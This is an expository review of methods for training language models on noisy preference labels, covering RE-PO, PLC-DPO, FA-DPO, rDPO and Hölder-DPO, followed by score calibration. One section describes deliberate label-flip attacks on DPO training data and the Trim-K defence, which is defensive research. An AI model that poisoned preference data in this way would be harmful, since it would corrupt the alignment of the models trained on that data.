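RE-PO (Cao et al., ICLR 2026) applies the same likelihood to language models. It does not need several annotators per pair because it compares each label with the language model's own prediction.

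That prediction comes from the DPO margin. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right],$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen answer is the better one with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, and the DPO loss is $-\log p$.

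The hidden variable is whether the label is correct. The recorded label can arise because the chosen answer is better and the annotator reported this correctly, or because the rejected answer is better and the annotator reversed it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

$$1 - r_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label is still 69% likely to be correct, as with the odd-looking label in the first section. If the annotator's reliability is 0.6, the probability that it is correct is $0.12/(0.12+0.32)$, or 27%.

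RE-PO then makes two updates. It trains the language model on both directions of each pair, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \big[(1-r_i)\log p_i + r_i \log(1-p_i)\big].$$

RE-PO also re-estimates each annotator's reliability, $\eta_k$. In the expected log-likelihood, $\eta_k$ appears only in the sum of $(1-r_i)\log\eta_k + r_i\log(1-\eta_k)$ over that annotator's labels, which is largest when $\eta_k$ equals the average of $1-r_i$. In practice, RE-PO works on small batches and moves each reliability a tenth of the way towards the batch average. The same procedure works with other preference losses, because a trainer can convert the difference between a pair's losses under the two possible preference orders into a probability.

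RE-PO weakens a suspicious label but does not reverse it unless the annotator's estimated reliability has fallen below 0.5. A pair pulls its own margin towards the recorded label by an amount proportional to $(1-r_i)-p_i$, which is positive whenever the annotator's reliability is above 0.5. In the example, the pull is 0.49 for the more reliable annotator and 0.07 for the other, compared with 0.80 in plain DPO. Cao and colleagues describe the second term of the loss as turning the update towards the opposite preference when a label looks wrong, which overstates the effect when reliability is above 0.5.

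### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, repeating the reliability update converges to an annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the language model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities $p$ match the true preference probabilities, and that these probabilities are not all 0.5 on the annotator's pairs.

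The proof shows why the second condition matters. The log-likelihood has a single peak in $\eta_k$, and each pair contributes to the peak's sharpness in proportion to $(2p-1)^2$. A pair with $p = 0.5$ contributes nothing, because a perfect annotator and a random one would both be equally likely to give either label. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, one pair with $p = 0.9$ gives about as much information about that reliability as 26 pairs with $p = 0.6$.

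The calibration assumption is harder to satisfy because the language model is trained on the labels it helps evaluate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable, and they start from models that already follow instructions well.

The researchers tested RE-PO's reliability estimates with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on copies of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and flipped growing numbers of them at random. The estimated reliability stayed close to the true one, both with a single annotator and with two annotators when only one became less reliable. RE-PO assumes that errors are random flips, so the experiment shows that it works when its noise model is right.

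### Results on AlpacaEval 2 and MultiPref

The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed reference model. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. IPO, SimPO and CPO are alternatives to DPO, and label smoothing treats every label as equally likely to be wrong.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
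|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the standard loss every time, by an average of 3.4 points, but lost to label smoothing twice. Some of the gains are small for this benchmark, where *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points on the unadjusted win rates of similar models. The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, came from the settings that Cao and colleagues found worked best on this benchmark. It fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points when they changed only the speed of the reliability updates, and it also depended on the initial reliability.

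These datasets do not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as if one annotator had produced them. MultiPref identifies its 227 human annotators, so RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B, with similar gains under a second judge. The estimated reliabilities were near 1 for most annotators and much lower for a minority. Cao and colleagues did not test a version with a single shared reliability, so it is unclear how much the individual estimates helped.

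Some of the lowest-scoring labels in the Mistral-7B data look clearly wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers began with the correct number, 13. The rejected answer added a short explanation, while the chosen one invented and answered further questions, some of them incorrectly. RE-PO gave this label a 3.7% probability of being correct.

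### Noise and near-indifference

Random mistakes and close calls both make labels look random. If $p$ is the true probability that answer A is the better one, an annotator with reliability $\eta$ chooses A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2\eta-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Very different combinations give the same result:

| True probability that A is better | Annotator reliability | Share of labels for A |
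|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 74% |
| 0.98 | 0.75 | 74% |

No number of labels on this pair can show whether the annotators are careless or the answers are close. DPO does not try to separate the two. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) notes that DPO's best margin for a pair is the log odds of the noisy label. With 10% of labels flipped, a true preference of 0.90 produces a margin of 1.5 instead of 2.2, and one of 0.99 produces 2.1 instead of 4.6. The model becomes less decisive, as it would if careful annotators had weaker preferences.

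Clear-cut pairs resolve this ambiguity. If one answer solves a sum correctly and the other is gibberish, $p$ is close to 1, and the share of labels for the gibberish is almost exactly $1-\eta$. Such pairs satisfy irreducibility, the condition that earlier made the contamination rate identifiable. A trainer could mix a few of them into each annotator's work.

Ordinary preference data may contain few pairs with large margins. Sun and colleagues plotted the margins of a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and found most pairs close to zero. On such pairs, RE-PO's score mostly reflects its existing estimate of the annotator's reliability. At $p = 0.5$ the two are equal, so a score of 0.9 means that RE-PO had already estimated the annotator to be 90% reliable, and it adds no information about that particular label.

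Sun and colleagues' own method, γ-PO, requires a larger margin on pairs the model already separates clearly and a smaller one on close pairs. They show that this is approximately label smoothing with a different strength for each pair. The method does not estimate the probability that a label is wrong.

### A third state for ties

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each preference label as clean, flipped or tied. A clean label marks the better answer as preferred, a flipped label marks the worse one, and a tie means there is too little reason to prefer either.

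The evidence is again the DPO margin, but PLC-DPO first standardises it by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. If $z$ is the standardised margin, the scores of the three states are

$$\text{clean: } a_c + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flipped: } a_f - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tie: } a_t - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2},$$

and a softmax turns them into weights. The constants $a$ are the logarithms of the initial state weights, which act as a prior, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the weights respond to the margin. If the three constants are equal, the main experiments' settings ($\tau_1 = 0.55$, $\tau_2 = 1.15$) give a pair one standard deviation below the average margin a flip weight of 0.91, a tie weight of 0.06 and a clean weight of 0.02. Cho and colleagues do not present the weights as calibrated probabilities.

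PLC-DPO uses the usual DPO loss for a clean pair, the DPO loss with the answers swapped for a flipped pair, and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for a tie, which is lowest when the margin $m$ is zero. It combines the three losses using the weights. Unlike RE-PO, it can train the model against a single label without first estimating that the annotator is usually wrong. To limit early mistakes, it uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training and afterwards corrects a pair strongly only when one state clearly dominates.

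Standardising makes the evidence for each pair relative to the average pair, so a label with a positive margin can count as suspicious if most other margins are larger. The softmax weights in the previous section had a similar problem.

### Does PLC-DPO find flips and ties?

Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped and measured how well the flip weight identified them. Theflip weight averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, was 0.731, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

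A separate test, which they call hard-pair corruption, gave worse results:

| Pairs flipped | Average clean weight | Average flip weight | Flip weight on flipped pairs | Flip weight on other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.676 | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.615 | 0.336 | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.543 | 0.417 | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.495 | 0.470 | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

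The averages move in the right direction as noise rises. But at 5% and 10% noise, the flipped pairs had lower flip weights than the rest, so searching for them among the lowest weights would have worked better than searching among the highest. Cho and colleagues point out that the other pairs also contain natural errors, which could bring the AUROC closer to 0.5 but would not normally push it below. One possible explanation is that the model already disagreed with the original labels on hard pairs, so flipping those labels brought the two into agreement.

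The tie weight responds only weakly to ties. Cho and colleagues used a model trained on unaltered data to score a dataset in which 30% of the pairs had answers with equal ratings. The average tie weight was 0.094 on those pairs and 0.084 on the others, an AUROC of 0.619. The flip weight separated the two groups slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.659. The method therefore treats many ties as possible flips, even though it has a separate state for ties.

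PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of equal-rated pairs rose from 0% to 30%. In a test on a small model with unaltered data, removing the tie state lowered the average win rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 points for removing the flip state.

### Two verdicts on RE-PO

PLC-DPO's main results cover 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Each result compares a method's answers directly with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the same data, so 50% means no difference. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5% and RE-PO 49.2%. Three other robust methods, including γ-PO, averaged between 46.7% and 50.3%. The runner-up, at 55.5%, is labelled rDPO, but the paper's citation for it is to a method that corrects for answer length, so it may not be the rDPO described below.

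RE-PO's result looks hard to reconcile with the gains that Cao and colleagues reported, but the two groups ran different experiments:

| | Cao and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, already tuned to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, tuned on a public chat dataset |
| Preference data | Answers sampled from the starting models; MultiPref | Four public datasets |
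| Opponent | Fixed reference answers | The model trained by plain DPO |
| Main judge | A language model | A reward model |
| RE-PO's result | 1.3 to 7.0 points above the standard loss | 49.2%, where 50% is equal to DPO |

A 49.2% win rate should not count as a defeat, because plain DPO also scored below 50% against another DPO run. Cho and colleagues retrained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run. The retrained models averaged 47.6%, 46.9% and 41.3% on three benchmarks. RE-PO's average also combines different results across models. After training on UltraFeedback, it averaged 51.2% with Llama-3-8B and 44.0% with Qwen2.5-7B.

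The results with added noise are a bigger problem for RE-PO, because random flips fit its assumptions. With 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, RE-PO scored 49.4% and 55.1% against DPO on one dataset, and 49.4% and 49.8% on another. PLC-DPO scored between 56.5% and 72.3%.

The scale of the margin may be part of the reason. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 by default. With that value, $p$ is still 0.38 even if training has shifted the log-probability ratio by 50 in favour of the rejected answer. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the probability that the label is correct then falls only to 0.85. RE-PO would therefore treat nearly all labels alike, whereas PLC-DPO rescales the margins before using them. Neither group tested this explanation.

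PLC-DPO's win rate averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two datasets with comparatively clean labels. The preferences of the reward model that judged these main results also differed from 22.9% of the labels on a set of unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, and PLC-DPO's flip weight predicted those differences with an AUROC of 0.779. Cho and colleagues offer this as independent support for the weights, but it also means that the corrections push the trained model towards the judge's preferences. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, with win rates of 56.75% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25% on the 80 prompts of another benchmark.

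### Disagreement that is not error

RE-PO assumes that each pair has one underlying preference and that an annotator who reports the opposite has made a mistake. Of the 10,461 MultiPref pairs that Cho and colleagues analysed, annotators agreed unanimously on only 4,413. They split on 4,774 and most often chose a tie on 1,274. The average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for split pairs and 0.100 for pairs where a tie was the most common choice. These differences are too small to classify individual pairs.

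Some of these disagreements reflect taste. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer short ones. A model that fits all the labels gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.8, so each label from the minority has a probability of 0.2. If RE-PO starts a minority annotator at a reliability of 0.9 and the model stays fixed, successive updates lower it to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.03. After the second update, the reliability is below 0.5, and RE-PO begins to train the model towards the answers this annotator rejected.

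Cao and colleagues call the annotators with low reliability on MultiPref noisy, but they also describe RE-PO as lowering the reliability of annotators whose labels conflict with the model's evolving preferences. These annotators could therefore be careless, careful but with unusual preferences, or a mix of the two. A benchmark with a single judge would not reveal the loss of a minority's views.

### Flip rates that vary between pairs

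Modeling each annotator with a single reliability also means assuming that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the flip probability depend on the pair. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability by logistic regression from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model assigns to them, and the size of the DPO margins. Long or confusing answers are harder to compare, so their labels may contain more mistakes. FA-DPO uses the predicted flip probability in the mixture likelihood and alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

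Two theorems support the method, but each assumes the other's conclusion. The first shows that training on noisy labels recovers the same language model as training on clean ones, provided the flip probabilities are right. The second shows that the regression converges to the correct flip probabilities if the language model's preferences are right. In practice, both the probabilities and the preferences start out wrong, so FA-DPO trains the language model for a while before fitting the regression. Skipping this warm-up cut accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% in one test.

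In a simulation that flipped 40% of the labels in HH-Golden, FA-DPO's model picked the better answer in 98.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 62.0% for the next best method. But the simulation used a logistic model of features similar to FA-DPO's to score the labels, and flipped every label that scored above a threshold. The researchers made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, where any errors came from the original data, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for the next best method and 68.2% for DPO, but its win rate was no better than DPO's.

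### Robust losses that do not score labels

A trainer who only wants a better model may not need a probability for each label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random and use the loss

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\ell'$ is the loss for its opposite. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. For example, with $p = 0.8$ for the true preference and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the clean loss is 0.223. The corrected loss is 0.050 if the label survives and 1.783 if it flips, and $0.9 \times 0.050 + 0.1 \times 1.783$ is again 0.223.

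This method, called rDPO, has a proven error bound for a simplified class of models. Label noise multiplies this bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That factor is 1.25 at 10% noise and 5 at 40%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size, offsetting 40% noise would take 25 times as much data. The flip rate is rarely known, so Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation.

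The mixture likelihood leads to the clean-data model if the flip probabilities are correct, as the first of the FA-DPO theorems shows. It has been criticised because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss, but this difference does not make the resulting model wrong.

The losses differ most in how they treat a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. The table shows how strongly a recorded label affects the margin, assuming a flip rate of 10%. For Hölder-DPO, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, it shows only the part of this effect that depends on the label, with the method's robustness parameter set to 1.

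| Loss | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| rDPO | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| RE-PO | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Under the first three losses, a label has more influence on training the more it contradicts the model. rDPO relies on the many correct labels to balance the flipped ones. Under RE-PO and Hölder-DPO, a label's influence eventually fades to zero as the contradiction grows, a property that statisticians call redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO and four variants, including rDPO, lack this property. The drawback is that a correct label also loses its influence if the model is confident and wrong.

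Hölder-DPO estimates the flip rate from the trained model and can then list the likely flips. Fujisawa and colleagues report that removing those labels from HH-RLHF improved several training methods. Hölder-DPO relies on the assumption that a correctly trained model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This holds for clear-cut pairs but not for near-ties. If the better answer wins only 55% of the time, the flipped label has a probability of 0.45.

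In Cao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, Hölder-DPO and rDPO had lower length-adjusted win rates (39.3 and 37.3) than DPO (40.8). The data had no added noise, so a robust loss had less to correct. Here too, a group was testing its competitors' methods.

### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip, and may choose ones that no model of accidental error would flag. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) therefore limits the damage that any set of up to $K$ flips could do, rather than identifying the flipped labels.

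The analysis covers models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a pair's label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. A trainer can therefore compute the size of this change for every pair before training, and it is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. The method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest changes. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

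In the main tests, an attacker flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels, and the researchers measured how far the resulting model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest potential effect, which are exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. For an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With this penalty, Trim-K gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO.

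The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, but a cautious trainer who sets $K$ too high loses good data. The deleted pairs are the ones whose answers differ most, so they may include many of the clear-cut comparisons that a method like RE-PO needs to tell whether an annotator was careless or the choice was close.

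## Whether the scores are calibrated

Most of the methods described so far attach a number between 0 and 1 to every example, and it is tempting to read that number as a probability. That reading is correct only if the number is calibrated. With $z$ as the hidden indicator of contamination, calibration means that

$$P(z = 1 \mid r = q) = q$$

for every value $q$ that the model assigns. To test this, a trainer needs examples whose true status someone has established independently of the scores.

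### Ranking, rate and calibration

Suppose a trainer scores 1,000 examples and then learns which of them are contaminated:

| Score | Examples | Contaminated | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share in each group against the score, so calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Here the middle group is on the diagonal, the low scores are somewhat too low, and the high scores are twice what they should be.

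The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. With $n_b$ of the $n$ examples in group $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed share}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|,$$

which gives $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.08$. The Brier score is the average of $(r_i - z_i)^2$ over single examples. It is lower when scores are calibrated and also when they separate good examples from bad ones. The next table compares the original scores with two alternatives for the same examples.

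| Scores for the three groups | Average score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.135 | 0.66 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.66 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.50 |

The first two sets rank the examples in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, and it can't be used to tell which set is calibrated. All three sets average 0.15, the true contamination rate, so the average doesn't distinguish them either. The last set is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing examples. It still has a better Brier score than the first set, because the first set's overconfidence worsens its score by more than its ranking improves it.

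Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, also found good ranking but poor calibration in random forests, a standard type of classifier, trained on small tables of data with wrong labels. The unadjusted probabilities ranked best of all the versions they compared, with an AUROC of 0.900, but had an ECE of 0.188. Their adjustment cut the ECE to 0.113 and lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.891.

Better model performance after training is even weaker evidence that the scores are calibrated, because the improvement may have another cause. For example, most of the Bayesian Data Scheduler's advantage over the best competing method came from mixing in the alignment data.

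ECE depends on how the trainer groups the scores, and Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. In the example, putting all 1,000 examples in one group would give an ECE of zero. Small groups give noisy estimates. Of 20 examples with a calibrated score of 0.31, anywhere from four to eight could easily be contaminated. Estimating the contaminated share to within five percentage points takes about 330 checked examples at that score.

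### The argument that Bayesian scores are calibrated by construction

There is a simple argument that a Bayesian model needs no such test. Suppose a computer draws the contamination rate and the other parameters from the prior, then draws each indicator, then draws the data from the matching distribution. The model sees only the data and computes $r$, the probability of contamination given those data. Now collect every case, across many such datasets, in which $r$ came out as 0.31. Each of them had a 31% chance of being contaminated given everything the model saw, so about 31% of the collection is contaminated. In symbols,

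$$P(z=1 \mid r=q) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(z=1 \mid \text{data}) \,\big|\, r=q\big] = q.$$

The standard worked example shows this with counts. In it, 95% of observations are good and come from $N(0,1)$, while 5% are contaminated and come from $N(0,10^2)$. Out of a million observations, about 421 good ones and 190 contaminated ones should fall between 2.95 and 3.05. The contaminated share is 190/611, or 0.31, which matches the score from the formula.

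The argument is valid, but it guarantees calibration only if the parameters really come from the assumed prior and the data from the assumed model. Even then, the guarantee covers an average over many datasets, while a trainer usually has one. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes Bayesian inference as calibrated only when averaged over the prior, and not in general at any single parameter value.

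Suppose, for example, that half of all files have a contamination rate of 1% and half have a rate of 9%, and that each file is too small to show which rate it has. An observation at 3 then gets a score of 0.31. This is correct across all files, but 8% of the observations at 3 are contaminated in the cleaner files and 46% in the others. With a large file, the model could estimate the rate and move its score towards whichever of these two values is right, provided that the assumed distributions were correct.

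### What simulation can check

The argument also assumes that the software computes the posterior correctly. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned the premise into a test of exactly that. For an outlier model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a contamination rate and the other parameters from the prior.
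2. Draw indicators and observations from the model with those parameters.
3. Give the sampler the observations without the indicators, and collect $L$ draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws fall below the true value of each parameter.

If the computation is right, every count from 0 to $L$ should be equally common over many repetitions. If the counts are uneven, their pattern helps to diagnose the fault. Too many in the middle indicate that the posteriors are too wide on average. Too many at both ends indicate that the posteriors are too narrow or that the draws are too similar to one another. Too many at one end indicate bias.

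Because the computer drew the indicators, a trainer can also group the simulated observations by score and draw a reliability diagram. In *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, Schad and Modrák (2024) distinguish this check from a weaker one, which tests only whether the average posterior probability of a hypothesis equals its prior probability. The overconfident scores in the first table would pass the weaker check. A program that gave every observation the prior rate, whatever the data, would pass both, and only a measure such as the Brier score or AUROC would show that its scores are uninformative.

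Schad and Modrák applied these checks to software that psychologists use to compare hypotheses. The results were accurate when the software gave no warning and could be biased when it did. Mixture samplers also give warnings, such as the divergences in Sedar and colleagues' line-fitting example. A simulation would show whether these warnings matter for the scores and how much error comes from using a single best estimate, as in the earlier example with an uncertain centre.

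Simulation cannot test whether the model describes the trainer's data, because the model produced the simulated data. Talts and colleagues say that the method checks only the computation and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. Cowley's motor model could pass, since its simulated noise would always be normal, and still overestimate contamination roughly ninefold on the skewed measurements. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds "checking" to the method's name because the procedure measures departures from calibration but does not correct them.

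Two later papers extend the idea. A vague prior on the contamination rate produces many simulated files that look nothing like the real one, so success on them may be weak evidence that the inference works on the real file. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore check whether the inference works conditional on the data the analyst observed. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) moves beyond finding faults and adjusts the results, aiming for roughly calibrated intervals.

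The main form of the Bayesian Data Scheduler does not fit this framework. Its flat prior on the individual scores has an infinite total, so the first step, drawing scores from the prior, is impossible. The version that scores examples with a small network has a proper prior, but each repetition would require fine-tuning a language model again. At the 0.64 hours that Hu and colleagues reported for one run, 200 repetitions would take more than five days on the same hardware.

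### Repairing a wrong contamination rate

The simplest way the premise can fail is that the assumed rate is wrong. In the worked example, suppose the trainer assumes 5% and the true rate is 1%. The prior odds should then be 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 19, so all the posterior odds are about 5.2 times too high.

| Observation | Score at an assumed rate of 5% | Correct score at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
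| 2 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

The middle of the range suffers most. On the log-odds scale the error is the same everywhere, so one subtraction corrects every score. If $\pi$ is the assumed rate and $\pi'$ the true one,

$$\log\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Here the shift is $-1.65$, and it leaves the order of the examples unchanged. The trainer still has to estimate the true rate of contamination, which takes a large sample when contamination is rare. An expert who reads 500 random examples from this file will find about five contaminated ones, give or take two.

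This correction can't fix the scores if the model assumes the wrong distribution for contaminated observations. Suppose the rate is 5%, but the contaminated observations form a tight cluster around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of spreading widely. The correct score for an observation at 2 is 0.44, but the model gives 0.04. For an observation at 4, the correct score is 0.10, but the model gives 0.94. The first score has to rise and the second has to fall, so no single shift can correct both.

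More flexible adjustments have the same limit. Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve with a fitted slope and offset. Isotonic regression replaces each score with a smoothed version of the observed share, constrained so that raising the score never lowers the result. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the examples. In the cluster example the order itself is wrong, so the best it can do is give the misordered examples similar scores.

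### Calibrating the classifier behind the score

Many detectors of wrong labels train an ordinary classifier on the noisy data and then measure how well each recorded label agrees with the classifier's predictions. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, asked whether calibrating the classifier first would make the trust scores more useful.

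Chibane and colleagues were concerned about rare classes. A classifier tends to be underconfident about a class that is much smaller than the other, so a detector takes that class's correctly labelled examples for mistakes. They demonstrated this on 100 artificial points, ten of them from the smaller class, with five labels flipped in each class. Without calibration, the detector gave its lowest trust scores to the examples labelled as the smaller class, but with calibration it flagged examples from both classes.

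The main experiment used 19 datasets of text and tabular data, with between about 1,900 and 200,000 examples. The wrong labels came from simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and made up between 3% and 50% of each dataset. These errors depend on an example's content, so they are more realistic than randomly flipped labels. For each dataset, the researchers calibrated the classifier on clean examples they had set aside, then computed trust scores. They deleted the least trusted examples and trained a new classifier on the rest. They chose how much to delete, from 10% to 90%, by testing on other clean examples.

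The table counts the datasets on which calibration made the final classifier's test loss better, left it equal or made it worse.

| Detector | Basis of the trust score | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | Lead of the recorded label over the next best, averaged over training | 15 / 3 / 1 | 14 / 3 / 2 |
| CleanLab | Average probability of the label, from models that did not train on it | 12 / 3 / 4 | 14 / 2 / 3 |
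| Consensus | Share of such models that predict the label | 13 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 5 / 2 |
| Small Loss | Loss on the label after training | 14 / 2 / 3 | 16 / 2 / 1 |

CleanLab is the detector from confident learning, a well-known approach to finding label errors in public datasets. All eight improvements were statistically significant, but their size varied widely. On a set of Amazon reviews, calibration cut AUM's test loss from 0.58 to 0.34, compared with 0.33 for perfect filtering and 0.63 for no filtering. On a tennis dataset, calibration changed nothing, but perfect filtering barely helped there either.

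Calibration also removed the bias against small classes, whose examples filtering had deleted faster than the rest. After calibration, the two rates were about equal. An existing correction, which adjusts the average confidence for each class, did not remove the bias. In a collection of text messages, 90% of them legitimate, the five messages with the lowest trust scores from uncalibrated AUM were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the bottom five included two spam messages that the rules had wrongly marked as legitimate.

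A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. It also mattered that the examples were clean. When the calibration set contained the same kind of errors as the training set, the detectors were not significantly worse than uncalibrated ones. Chibane and colleagues conclude that calibration seems consistently beneficial whatever the noise, but their plot shows results scattered evenly on both sides of no change, so it is safer to conclude that calibrating on noisy examples had no clear benefit or harm.

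These results concern how useful the trust scores are for filtering. The researchers measured test loss and balanced accuracy, but never checked whether labels with a trust score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A calibrated classifier doesn't ensure that they are, because its probability for a label doesn't account for the annotator having chosen that label. That choice is further evidence. In the earlier RE-PO example, a reliable annotator's choice raised the probability that the recorded label was correct from 20% to 69%.

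### When the reference labels are wrong too

Every measure so far requires labels showing which examples are contaminated, and in practice those labels come from reviewers who make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of contaminated examples and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, this reviewer will flag 65% of the examples scored 0.80 and nearly 9% of those scored 0.05. The high scores will then look too high and the low scores too low, and a trainer who adjusts them to match the reviewer will make them worse. Reviewing more examples does not remove this error, and taking a majority vote among several reviewers may not either.

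Hanada and Futami correct for the reviewers' mistakes instead. Let $a$ be the probability that a reviewer flags a good example and $b$ the probability that the reviewer flags a contaminated one. With $A = 1$ for a flag and $A = 0$ otherwise, they replace $A$ with

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}.$$

In the example, a flag counts as 1.27 and the absence of one as $-0.07$. Among the examples scored 0.80, these values average $0.65 \times 1.27 - 0.35 \times 0.07$, which recovers 0.80. The trainer computes the ECE from these corrected values. If $a$ and $b$ are close together, the division magnifies chance variation, so a poor reviewer adds little information even after correction.

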